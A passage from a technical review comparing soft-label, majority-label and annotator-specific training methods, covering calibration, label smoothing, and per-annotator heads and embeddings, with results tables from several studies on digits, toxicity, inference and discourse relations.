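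A smaller experiment on handwritten digits gave a similar result. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error rate from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised its student's from 0.74% to 0.91%. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing pulls all the training images of a class into a tight cluster inside the network, about equally far from every other class, so the teacher's probabilities no longer show, for example, which cats look like dogs.

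Item-level information can help even when no annotator disagreed. If training on human label distributions beats label smoothing, that does not prove human disagreement is responsible, because a teacher model's probabilities might have given the same advantage.

### Were the new majority labels simply better?

Many comparisons of soft and original labels can't rule out that the gain came from re-annotation correcting the labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio designed *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* to avoid this problem. They took about 3,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and about 2,500 synthetic digits from Ambiguous-MNIST. A generative network made the synthetic images by blending two digits, and a classifier trained on MNIST supplied their label probabilities. The study deliberately included many images that were hard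 for a simple network to learn, so the sample is more ambiguous than MNIST as a whole.

The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, France and Germany, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Each image received about six annotations. In the main version of the soft labels, a "yes" counted as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, and the researchers rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1 before averaging over people. Someone who answers "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributes 0.67 to 7 and 0.33 to 1. These soft labels therefore mix disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty.

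The new majority label differed from the original top label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones. The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, with six random starting points each. Any improvement from the original to the new majority labels comes from re-annotation, and any further improvement with the soft labels comes from keeping the votes. The table gives the range over the three networks, in percentage points of accuracy against the new majority labels. An image is contested if its annotators disagreed.

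| Test images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, contested | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, contested | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Better majority labels explain most of the gain on unanimous synthetic images, where many of the original labels did not match human judgment, but little of the gain on MNIST. Soft labels improved accuracy in every case, but on MNIST the gains were statistically significant only on contested images and only for the two stronger networks.

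The predicted probabilities improved more than accuracy did. For LeNet, the strongest network, replacing the new majority labels with soft labels lowered the KL divergence between people's answers and its predictions from 1.66 to 0.67 on contested MNIST images and from 0.91 to 0.48 on contested synthetic images. The divergence barely changed on unanimous images, from 0.175 to 0.181 on MNIST and from 0.266 to 0.262 on the synthetic digits.

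Soft labels didn't appear to hurt the network's predictions on unanimous images, as they should have if they had only made it less confident everywhere. This suggests that LeNet learned something about which images were ambiguous. The evidence isn't conclusive, because lower confidence also reduces the penalty when the network misreads a clear image, which could have hidden the harm. During training on MNIST, the correlation between LeNet's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was also stronger with soft labels (−0.70) than with majority labels (−0.47).

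Soft labels also made the networks' confidence more consistent from one starting point to another. Late in training, LeNet's average confidence on contested synthetic images was 0.61 with soft labels, with a standard deviation of 0.005, compared with 0.73 and 0.03 with majority labels. But for two of the three networks, accuracy on contested synthetic test images varied more between starting points with soft labels.

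The synthetic digits' original labels resemble those used in distillation, since they are soft, vary from image to image and come from a model. When Pavlovic and colleagues trained LeNet on them, its accuracy on contested images was 88.0% against those same labels but only 56.3% against the human majority. Its KL divergence from people's answers was 1.61, much worse than when it was trained on human majority labels. Training on soft labels that vary by image is therefore not enough if those labels don't match people's answers. But a third of these labels also had a different top answer from the human majority, so the comparison can't show how labels from a good teacher model would have done.

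Pavlovic and colleagues did not test label smoothing or temperature scaling. Their comparison removes the effect of better majority labels, but the remaining gain could come from lower confidence, item-level information or both.

### How far does calibration go without retraining?

Bisharat and colleagues included those missing controls in their study of cyberbullying severity. They started with a language model trained on majority labels and added one source of improvement at a time. The last step used a second model that was identical except that it learned from label distributions.

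| Step | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Richer map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Same map fitted to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on label distributions, then mapped | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated floor | 0.069 | 100% |

The richer map transforms the model's probabilities p into

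q = softmax(W log p + b)

With three labels, the map has 12 parameters: nine in the 3-by-3 matrix W and three in b. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W divides every entry by T and b is zero. The map can also correct for particular labels, for example by moving probability from "severe" to "moderate" if the model predicts "severe" too often. It applies the same correction to every comment, so it contains no information about individual comments, even when Bisharat and colleagues fit it to human votes. Fitting it to one vote per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five, with a Brier score of 0.146 in both cases.

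An even simpler method achieved nearly as much. Bisharat and colleagues kept only the model's top answer and replaced its probabilities with the average votes for comments that received that answer, so every comment the model called "mild" had the same prediction. The Brier score was 0.154, about the same as the 0.155 for the model trained on label distributions before mapping. Most of the improvement therefore required only knowing how people's votes usually split at each severity level.

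The floor reflects the chance variation in five votes, which prevents even a perfect model from matching every observed share. It is probably too low, because Bisharat and colleagues calculated it as if the observed votes were the true label distributions. Disagreement among five votes is on average about a fifth lower than in the population. Correcting for this would raise the floor to roughly 0.086 and slightly increase every percentage in the table, but the order of the steps would stay the same.

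The benefit of temperature scaling also looks smaller on some measures. It reduced the Brier score by 38% but total variation distance by only 17%, from 0.318 to 0.263. The Brier score squares errors, so the largest count most, and lowering confidence corrects those best. Baan and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely improved the match with human votes on language inference, but they measured total variation, so their finding conflicts less with these results than it seems to.

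### Softened labels and the remaining gain

Bisharat and colleagues also trained models on smoothed labels and SORD targets. The table shows the scores before and after they applied the map fitted to label distributions, except for macro-F1, which is shown only before mapping.

| Training target | Macro-F1 | Brier score | Brier score after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.685 | 0.294 | 0.144 |
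| Label smoothing | 0.690 | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| SORD | 0.695 | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Label distribution | 0.696 | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Ordinary label smoothing helped little, probably because it was much too mild. It left more than 90% of the probability on the majority label, although in about three quarters of the comments, no severity level got more than three of the five votes. SORD nearly matched training on label distributions without using any minority votes. Its targets happen to suit this dataset because 69% of disagreements were between neighboring levels. SORD's macro-F1 was also almost the same as that of training on label distributions, so the small gain in choosing the top answer may come entirely from softer targets.

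Training on label distributions still had an advantage of about 0.006 after mapping. This could come from item-level information, since all the models received the same general correction. The advantage is small but probably real. When Bisharat and colleagues hid one vote per comment from both training and calibration, the distribution-trained model predicted the hidden vote better than the majority-trained one in all ten splits, and in each of five repetitions with different random seeds. The advantages over label smoothing and SORD are less certain, because neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On comments with the majority label "severe", training on label distributions brought no clear benefit.

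The model seems to have learned little about which comments would divide annotators. The rank correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of the annotators' votes was only 0.12. The model also matched the votes best on comments with a 3-2 split and worst on unanimous ones, as would be expected if it predicted a similar split for most comments.

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the main steps on EPIC, a dataset of irony judgments, and ConvAbuse, which grades abuse on five levels. The figures are shares of the possible improvement in Brier score.

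| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to label distributions | Training on label distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

On all three datasets, temperature scaling provided most of the improvement that any method achieved, and training on label distributions added a little more. The benefit of the richer map did not carry over. On ConvAbuse, even the best method achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

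### Both groups gain, but the gap remains

EPIC also records the annotators' gender. Men called 32% of items ironic and women 30%, but their majority labels differed on 26% of items. Bisharat and colleagues scored each model separately against the men's and women's votes.

| Model | Brier score, men's votes | Brier score, women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
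| Same model, calibrated to label distributions | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Predictions improved for both groups, again mostly through calibration. The gap between the groups was 0.037 with the calibrated model and 0.038 with the distribution-trained one, a difference well within chance. Both models give one prediction per item, so neither can match both men and women on an item that divides them. Some of the gap may have causes other than worse representation. For example, if fewer women labeled each item, their observed shares would vary more by chance and be harder to match.

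### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Pavlovic and colleagues found large benefits from training on soft labels, while Bisharat and colleagues found only small ones. Much of the conflict comes from what each study compared. Before any calibration, switching from majority labels to label distributions reduced the Brier score by 47% in the cyberbullying study and reduced LeNet's by about a third on contested digits of both kinds. The benefit in the cyberbullying study shrank only after the researchers also calibrated the majority-trained model. The majority-trained digit networks were not calibrated, so their disadvantage probably includes a good deal of ordinary overconfidence.

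Item-level information may still matter more for digits than for cyberbullying. A badly written 7 may look like a 1, while a badly written 4 may look like a 9, and a network can detect the difference. Applying the same correction to every image can't add this information if the network's scores don't already contain it. The CIFAR-10H experiments of Peterson and colleagues support this idea. More than a third of their improvement in cross-entropy with human answers depended on having labels for each image instead of each category. In the cyberbullying study, most of the disagreement was between neighboring severity levels, which a general rule can predict fairly well.

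The accuracy gains on digits are harder to attribute. Temperature scaling can't explain them, because it never changes a network's top answer, but label smoothing might. A more decisive test would shuffle the human soft labels among training images with the same majority label. This would preserve the majority labels, the average confidence and the usual confusions between digits, and remove only the link between each image and its votes. Applying temperature scaling to every network before comparing them would correct any remaining difference in overall confidence.

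## When does soft-label training beat majority-vote training on language tasks?

On language tasks, soft labels nearly always bring a model's probabilities closer to the annotators' answers. They less reliably help the model pick the majority label. Whether they do depends partly on the quality of the votes behind each soft label and partly on the model.

### The number and quality of votes

Uma and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets with several judgments per item. Two were the image sets CIFAR-10H and LabelMe. The four language tasks were tagging each word in a tweet with its part of speech, deciding whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned, finding relations between medical terms, and natural language inference. They scored every model on its top answers and on how closely its predictions matched the share of annotators who chose each label. The comparison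 also included gold labels from experts or adjudicators.

Uma and colleagues found that the best training method depended heavily on the dataset and the type of score. On large datasets with many judgments per item from good annotators, soft labels beat both majority labels and gold labels on both types of score. On other datasets, training on gold and soft labels together generally gave the best top answers. The clearest example of the first kind of dataset is CIFAR-10H, which contains images, so the evidence that soft labels alone can beat gold labels is probably weaker for text than for images.

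The part-of-speech data shows why expert (gold) labels can help. *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025) reports that the crowd's most popular tag matches the expert's for only 80% of words, even though each word has at least five crowd labels. Agreement on CIFAR-10H is 99%. Some mismatches are defensible. For example, "stone" in "stone lion" could be an adjective or a noun. Others are mistakes, and a model trained only on the crowd's votes learns them, but expert labels can correct them.

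In *Beyond Black & White* (2021), Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues proposed training a model on both kinds of label jointly, with the standard label as the main task and the soft label as an auxiliary one. The model can then learn that annotators split over "stone" while its main output still learns the expert's tag.

The combination makes most sense when the standard label comes from an expert. A majority label adds no information because the votes already determine it. Kurniawan and colleagues tested such a combination with majority labels and scored the model's soft-label output. The combination ranked seventh among the 13 alternatives to ordinary majority-label training.

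Earlier results were less favorable to soft labels. Uma and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Jamison and Gurevych in which keeping all the votes did not beat using gold or majority labels. The study scored only the models' top answers, so its scores would not have shown any improvement in the predicted label shares.

Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict politeness ratings from a fixed OpenAI model's text features, using about seven votes per text. Accuracy was 52.0% with either soft or majority labels, but the KL divergence from people's answers was 0.361 with soft labels and 0.430 with majority labels. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item, soft labels also raised accuracy, from 51.8% to 55.3%. The larger number of votes may explain why accuracy rose only on ChaosNLI, but the two datasets also involve different tasks.

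### Fourteen methods on six datasets

Kurniawan and colleagues tested more recent language models on tasks ranging from hate speech to law. They trained two models with roughly 100 million parameters each, RoBERTa and TwHIN-BERT, which was pretrained on Twitter posts. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on every dataset except the Arabic one.

The 14 methods included majority labels, soft labels and repeated labelling, which treats every vote as a separate example. Others gave more weight to items whose annotators usually sided with the majority, and still others used an evaluation measure such as Jensen-Shannon divergence as the training loss. Two of each model's six scores compared its top answers with the majority labels, and the other four compared its probabilities with the annotators' votes.

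A "setting" here is one combination of dataset, model and score, and the two halves of ChaosNLI count as separate datasets. Repeated labelling and soft labels each did substantially better than majority labels in 68 of the 78 settings, and in 65 settings both did. The last two columns of the table are derived from the exceptions that Kurniawan and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Task | Items | Votes per item | Wins, repeated labelling | Wins, soft labels |
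|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | Hate speech | 1,000 | 6 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| MD-Agreement | Offensive language | 10,000 | 5 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| ArMIS | Misogyny, in Arabic | 1,000 | 3 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| ChaosNLI | Language inference | 3,000 | 100 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| MFRC | Moral sentiment | 18,000 | 3.4 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| TAG | Areas of law | 11,000 | 5.5 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

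Both methods beat majority-vote training in every MFRC setting, even though MFRC has only slightly more votes per item than ArMIS, so having few votes per item did not by itself prevent a gain. MFRC also has about 18 times as many items, which gives a model more chances to average out the noise in individual votes. But ArMIS is unusual in several other ways, and its results varied more between training runs, so its small size may not be the only reason the methods failed there.

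The datasets don't show a simple effect of subjectivity either. Judgments of offensive language and moral sentiment both depend on personal views, but only offensive language produced exceptions. TAG, which lawyers labelled, had as many exceptions as MD-Agreement, which crowdworkers labelled.

Methods more elaborate than soft labels or repeated labelling rarely did better. Soft labels or repeated labelling was among the best methods in 70 of the 78 settings, and seven of the eight exceptions were on MFRC. When another method used an evaluation measure as its training loss, both still did at least as well as that method on that measure in 23 of 26 comparisons. Some of the alternatives failed badly. Training on the smallest loss among an item's votes, which lets a model ignore all but one opinion, did worse than majority labels on ArMIS and on both halves of ChaosNLI. With soft accuracy as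 the loss, TwHIN-BERT made the same prediction for every tweet in HS-Brexit, apparently because hateful tweets were much rarer than others.

### Larger models and majority-label scores

Across the 78 settings, most of the exceptions involved Llama and a score based on the majority label.

| Model | Scored against | Settings | Wins, repeated labelling | Wins, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 million parameters | Majority label | 14 | 12 | 12 |
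| About 100 million parameters | Label distribution | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Majority label | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Label distribution | 24 | 24 | 22 |

With the smaller models, repeated labelling and soft labels failed to beat majority labels only on ArMIS. With Llama, repeated labelling failed to beat majority labels on accuracy for HS-Brexit, and on both majority-label scores for MD-Agreement and TAG. Soft labels failed on both majority-label scores for all three of these datasets, and on two of the four distribution scores for HS-Brexit.

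Training Llama on the annotators' votes improved its top answers about half the time, but almost always improved its predicted label shares. One possible reason is that the label shares had more room for improvement. When trained on the majority labels of MD-Agreement, Llama and TwHIN-BERT were both about 81% accurate, but Llama's soft accuracy, its overlap with the annotators' votes, was 0.770, compared with 0.811 for TwHIN-BERT. On HS-Brexit, Llama already chose the majority label for 95% of the tweets, so its top answers had little room to improve.

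The comparison between model sizes is not entirely fair. Kurniawan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size of the smaller models but used default settings for Llama to save computation. Llama's weaker match with the votes may therefore come partly from its training settings.

### Why did repeated labelling do better with Llama?

Repeated labelling and soft labels have the same average loss when each item has the same number of votes. They generally performed about equally well in these experiments, but repeated labelling did better with Llama on HS-Brexit and ChaosNLI. Its longer training probably doesn't explain the difference, because soft-label training did not improve when given the same number of updates.

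Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that repeated labelling gives a model more freedom because the model can approach the distribution over many steps, one vote at a time, instead of having to match it all at once, as a soft label requires. They suspect that only large models have enough capacity to benefit, but they did not test the idea.

Another possibility is that the noise in single votes is itself useful. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh calculate how much noise there is. If a model predicts probabilities q, the annotators' shares are p, and e_y is the target that puts all the probability on one randomly drawn vote y, then the expected squared size of the gradient on the model's scores is

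E‖q − e_y‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σ p_k²

The first term on the right is the squared gradient for the soft label, and 1 − Σ p_k² is the additional noise. This noise is greatest on the items that divide annotators most. It is zero for a unanimous item and 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48 for a 3-2 vote, so even a model that already predicts (0.6, 0.4) keeps receiving gradients in both directions.

Noise of this kind can steer training towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the network's weights have little effect on the loss. Researchers often associate flatness with better predictions on new data. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments on CIFAR-10H, the largest curvature of the loss was 105 for networks trained on sampled votes and 242 for networks trained on soft labels. But flatness doesn't guarantee good predictions, since the flattest networks were trained on votes shuffled among the images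 and their accuracy was close to chance.

The image results also match only part of the pattern with Llama. Single votes did better than soft labels when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used between 5 and 50 votes per image, but about equally well when they used the full distributions. Noise might therefore explain the advantage on HS-Brexit, which has six votes per tweet, but it is a less plausible explanation for ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. Kurniawan and colleagues did not tune Llama's learning rate, so the default rate may also have suited repeated labelling better.

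The lawyers' pairwise comparisons of methods on TAG also don't support a general preference for repeated labelling with large models. With Llama, soft labels came first of 13 methods, majority labels fourth and repeated labelling eighth. With RoBERTa, soft labels came fifth, repeated labelling sixth and majority labels eighth. Small differences in rank mean little, because each pair of methods received only about eight judgments per model.

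Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested a version of repeated labelling that needs less compute because it doesn't enlarge the dataset. Each pass through the data uses one vote per item, and the following pass uses the next vote. With ten votes per image, its cross-entropy against the full human distribution was 0.537, compared with 0.579 for soft labels. The experiment covered only images, though the method might work for language models too.

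### New domains and new annotators

A model often has to handle text that differs from its training data, or serve people whose views differ from those of its annotators. Wright and Augenstein tested both situations using only crowd labels for training. For entailment, they trained on 800 sentence pairs and tested on SNLI, a dataset from another source. For part-of-speech tagging, they trained on tweets and tested on *Wall Street Journal* articles. For toxicity, the training and test comments came from the same collection, but the training labels came from annotators recruited partly for being African American or LGBTQ, while the test labels were the majority vote of a general pool of annotators.

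The researchers compared majority labels with seven kinds of soft label, including the usual vote shares. Some of the others give more weight to annotators who often agree with the majority. The rest use statistical models to estimate each annotator's errors and then calculate how probable each label is. The researchers also averaged all seven into one. The table gives F1 in points and the log score (lower is better), both measured against a single correct label. Temperature scaling, applied before calculating the log score, removes most differences in overall confidence.

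| Task | Target | F1 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Majority label | 60.7 | 0.596 |
| Entailment | Vote shares | 68.3 | 0.637 |
| Entailment | Average of seven soft labels | 63.3 | 0.595 |
| Part of speech | Majority label | 69.8 | 0.712 |
| Part of speech | Vote shares | 68.5 | 0.708 |
| Part of speech | Average of seven soft labels | 70.1 | 0.687 |
| Toxicity | Majority label | 68.3 | 0.459 |
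| Toxicity | Vote shares | 68.9 | 0.613 |
| Toxicity | Average of seven soft labels | 68.1 | 0.440 |

Training on the usual vote shares gave a worse log score than training on majority labels on entailment, and a much worse one on toxicity. Training on the average of seven soft labels gave a better log score than majority labels on all three tasks, though by only 0.001 on entailment. The entailment results are weak evidence for either method, because F1 for majority-label training varied by about ten points depending on the starting point.

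Despite the poor toxicity score, training on vote shares gave lower errors than most of the other methods when Wright and Augenstein compared predictions with the general pool's actual vote shares. A model can therefore predict the split in opinion well but do badly at assigning probability to the majority label.

Statistical corrections for annotator error had mixed effects on toxicity classification. MACE and GLAD lowered F1 to 64.0 and 60.6. Wright and Augenstein advise against methods based on annotator skill for subjective tasks. Such methods can treat an unpopular opinion as poor work. But the Dawid-Skene model, which also estimates each annotator's errors, had the highest F1, at 71.1, so the advice seems too broad.

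An earlier version of this research, *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2022), also tested expert labels. On entailment and medical relations, which each had fewer than 1,000 training items, soft labels alone did better than expert labels, and adding expert labels to the soft ones reduced performance. Expert labels alone were best for part-of-speech tagging, perhaps because the experts had corrected the output of a tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, the same kind of text as the test set.

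These results limit when the advice to combine gold and soft labels applies. Gold labels are most useful when the test labels come from the same source, as in Uma and colleagues' experiments. If the text or the standard for a correct answer changes, matching the original experts more closely may not help.

### A harder case: how two sentences connect

In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) tested soft labels on a task in which even trained annotators often disagree. A discourse relation is the logical link between two pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. It is implicit when no word like "because" marks it. In one example, the first sentence says that the planet has no room for two factions that both want to rule it, and the second says that one of them must give way. The first sentence gives a cause if "must" means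 that this is inevitable, but the second is more of a judgment if "must" expresses an obligation.

Crowdworkers labelled each item by choosing a connecting word that fit between its two sentences, and each item received about ten answers. Yung and colleagues sorted the answers into either 5 broad classes or 17 narrower ones and trained RoBERTa on each version. They tried majority labels, vote shares, and a multi-label target that treats every label with at least 20% of the votes as correct.

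| Training target | Accuracy, 5 classes | Accuracy, 17 classes | Macro-F1, 17 classes | Manhattan distance, 17 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 58% | 44% | 0.24 | 1.126 |
| Multi-label | 57% | 29% | 0.21 | 1.021 |
| Vote shares | 60% | 47% | 0.28 | 0.878 |

With 17 classes, training on vote shares brought the predictions significantly closer to people's answers, but the remaining Manhattan distance of 0.878 means that about 44% of the probability was still on the wrong labels. The gains in choosing the majority label were small, and only the gain in macro-F1 with 17 classes was statistically significant. The five-class distances are harder to trust because the majority-trained model's reported Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.748 is impossible given its reported Manhattan distance of 0.570.

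The multi-label target did much worse at choosing the majority label because it discards how many people chose each label. If ten people split 6-2-2, it marks all three labels as equally correct. To match or beat majority labels, the target therefore has to preserve how many people chose each answer, not just that they disagreed.

Some of the disagreement in this dataset is noise. Yung and colleagues examined 300 annotations, three for each of 100 items. In 35% of them, the annotator agreed with at least one of the other two. Another 31% differed because the text was ambiguous, 15% because the item was hard to interpret, and 8% because of the task's design. They found no justification for the remaining 11%. Some annotators also chose "no relation" when they were unsure, so a vote for that label sometimes meant only that the item was difficult.

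Yung and colleagues also trained a model that learns how individual annotators tend to label. Given the identities of each test item's annotators, it predicted the majority label 70% of the time with 5 classes, far more often than the model trained on vote shares. With 17 classes, its accuracy was 40%, lower than with ordinary majority-label training.

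## How can a model represent each annotator separately?

Because soft labels don't record which annotators dissented, a model trained on them can't predict what a particular person would answer. That task, called perspectivist prediction, requires a model trained with a record of who gave each label. The main designs bring in the annotator's identity after the model's prediction, in its last layer, or among its inputs.

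### One matrix per annotator

Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, introduced the crowd layer, which sits on top of an ordinary classifier during training. The classifier produces one set of probabilities q for each item, shared by everyone. The crowd layer then predicts the label that annotator r would give:

o_r = softmax(W_r q)

The network learns a separate matrix W_r for each annotator, with one row and one column per label. The loss is the cross-entropy between o_r and the label that annotator r gave. Annotators who did not label the item add nothing to the loss. After training, the user removes the crowd layer and uses q as the model's answer.

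Suppose the shared prediction for a post is 0.8 for "hateful" and 0.2 for "not hateful". A lenient annotator labels about half of all hateful posts "not hateful" but rarely makes the opposite mistake. A matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2, 3) represents this pattern. Her score for "hateful" is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.6, and her score for "not hateful" is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.2. Softmax turns these scores into a 0.35 probability that she votes "hateful", compared with 0.8 in the shared prediction.

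The last two columns of the table give the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly a single vote would push the shared probability of "hateful" up or down.

| Annotator | Rows of the matrix | Chance of a "hateful" vote | Upward push from "hateful" | Downward push from "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Reliable | (3, 0), (0, 3) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 5.15 |
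| Lenient | (2, 0), (2, 3) | 0.35 | 1.94 | 1.06 |

A "not hateful" vote from the lenient annotator has only about a fifth of the effect of the same vote from the reliable one, because she often votes that way even when the text is hateful. Her "hateful" votes have more than twice the effect of his.

In the first row, the identity matrix leaves q unchanged, but the softmax that follows lowers 0.8 to 0.65. With two labels and an identity matrix, the output could not exceed 0.73 even if q gave one label a probability of 1, so training has to enlarge the matrix's entries to represent a reliable person. The entries are therefore scores rather than probabilities of particular mistakes.

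Rodrigues and Pereira assume that each item has one true label and that annotators report noisy versions of it. The loss doesn't force q to represent the true label, because swapping the two labels in q and the columns in every matrix would give identical predictions for every annotator. Rodrigues and Pereira start all the matrices at the identity to steer training towards the intended solution. They found that adding more parameters per annotator made q harder to interpret. The method fails if most annotators answer at random.

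After training on 1,000 of the LabelMe photographs, a model with the crowd layer reached 83.2% accuracy against the reference labels, compared with 76.7% using majority labels and 80.8% using labels from the Dawid-Skene model. An older method that alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each annotator's errors reached 82.7%, so the crowd layer's main advantage over it is simplicity.

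The crowd layer is less suitable for representing opinions. Its prediction for each annotator depends on the item only through q, which is a single number when there are two labels. If two jokes have the same q, the model must predict that a given annotator will answer both the same way. It therefore cannot represent someone who objects to jokes about religion but not to jokes about politics with the same q.

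### One output layer per annotator

Annotator-specific heads remove this restriction. A shared network turns the item x into a long list of numbers h, and each annotator has an output layer that reads the whole list:

h = f(x), q_r = softmax(V_r h + b_r)

Each annotator r has their own weights V_r and offsets b_r. The loss sums −ln q_r(y_r) over the annotators who labelled the item, where y_r is the label annotator r gave. If all the heads had the same weights, this would be repeated labelling.

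In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used heads to grade diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The network had 31 heads, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. The test labels came from three specialists who discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

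The baseline was trained on the doctors' average opinion, a soft label, and got the five-point grade wrong on 23.8% of test images. Training a separate head for each doctor and averaging their predictions reduced this to 21.9%. Learning how much weight to give each head reduced it to 20.6%. To learn the weights, Guan and colleagues combined the predictions of the heads for doctors who had not graded an image and compared the result with the grades from the doctors who had.

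Separate heads can beat soft labels partly because an image's soft label depends on which doctors happened to grade it. Two nearly identical images can have different targets because one went to stricter doctors. This difference is noise to a model with a single output, but a model with a head for each doctor can learn how strict each one is.

Like Rodrigues and Pereira, Guan and colleagues wanted a single answer, in their case a diagnosis. But their network makes a separate prediction for each doctor, and a user can keep those predictions instead of combining them.

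### Averaging the heads or counting their votes

Suppose three heads give a post a 60%, 30% and 90% probability of being labelled "hateful". The average is 60%. If we instead take each head's more likely label, two of the three are "hateful", or about 67%.

If the heads are well calibrated, the average estimates the share of the three people who would choose "hateful". Voting discards each head's confidence. If the first head's prediction fell from 51% to 49%, the average would fall only from 57% to 56%, but the vote share would drop from two thirds to one third. Averaging is therefore better for estimating a label distribution.

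### Eighteen annotators of hate speech

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used a separate head for each annotator on tasks where they expected annotators to hold different views. Their main dataset, the Gab Hate Corpus, has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, and most posts have three labels. They compared four BERT-based models on predicting the majority label. The models with an output for every annotator did so by a vote among all 18 predictions.

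| Model | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not tested | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One output layer with 18 yes-or-no outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| 18 annotator-specific heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The separate models were the worst at predicting majority labels, probably because each learned only from the posts one annotator had labeled. Heads share what the rest of the network learns from all the annotators, and they added less than two minutes to the training time.

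The gain of 2.2 points over majority-label training may not come entirely from modelling annotators separately. With two labels, a softmax head can express the same predictions as a single yes-or-no output, so the models in the last two rows are nearly equivalent. Their scores still differ by 2.6 points, which suggests that training details matter just as much. The majority-trained model also flagged too many posts, with a precision of 49.5% and a recall of 68.8%, and a stricter threshold might have raised its F1. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not score that model on individual labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much separate heads improve predictions of a particular person's answer.

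They repeated the comparison on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by 82 people, using six emotions such as anger and joy. Heads did better than majority-label training on only two of the six. Many annotators had too few examples, and for some emotions a head might have no positive examples. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, heads did better on four emotions. Averaged over all six, though, both methods scored about 45.3 points.

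The heads also provide an estimate of disagreement. If n_1 of the n heads vote "hateful" and n_0 vote "not hateful", the variance of the votes is

n_1 n_0 / n²

which ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.25 for an even split. On the Gab posts, this variance correlated better with the annotators' actual disagreement than two estimates from the majority-trained model. One was that model's own output probability. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network repeatedly and measures how much the prediction changes. On GoEmotions, the heads gave the best estimate for every emotion except joy, where they fell behind on the full set of annotators.

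The variance also helped identify errors. It averaged 0.049 when the heads' majority vote was correct, about the variance of a 17-1 split, and 0.170 when the vote was wrong, close to that of a 14-4 split.

Separate heads may not be necessary for predicting disagreement. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, without information about who gave which label. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' disagreement, similar to that of the heads. The majority-trained model did worse at least partly because its training labels contained no disagreement. The study did not include a soft-label model, which would have been a stronger baseline.

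### A learned vector for each person

A model can also take the annotator as an input. Every person gets an embedding, a short list of numbers e_r that the model learns during training, and one network predicts the label from the item and the person together:

q_r = g(h, e_r)

Xu and Jurgens consider this the design that can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each, because all annotators share the network g. Annotators who answer alike can end up with similar embeddings, so training on one person's labels also improves the model's predictions for others.

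The network has to model interactions between the item and the annotator. If it only added a score for the item to a score for the annotator, each annotator's embedding would act as a constant offset, making some annotators stricter than others on every post. A network that also multiplies the item and annotator inputs can represent someone who is strict about religion and relaxed about politics.

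### Choosing whose votes count

Jury learning uses annotator embeddings to let the user of a classifier choose whose opinions determine its output. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning* with 107,620 social-media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators also reported their gender, race, age, education and politics, whether they were parents, and whether they considered religion important.

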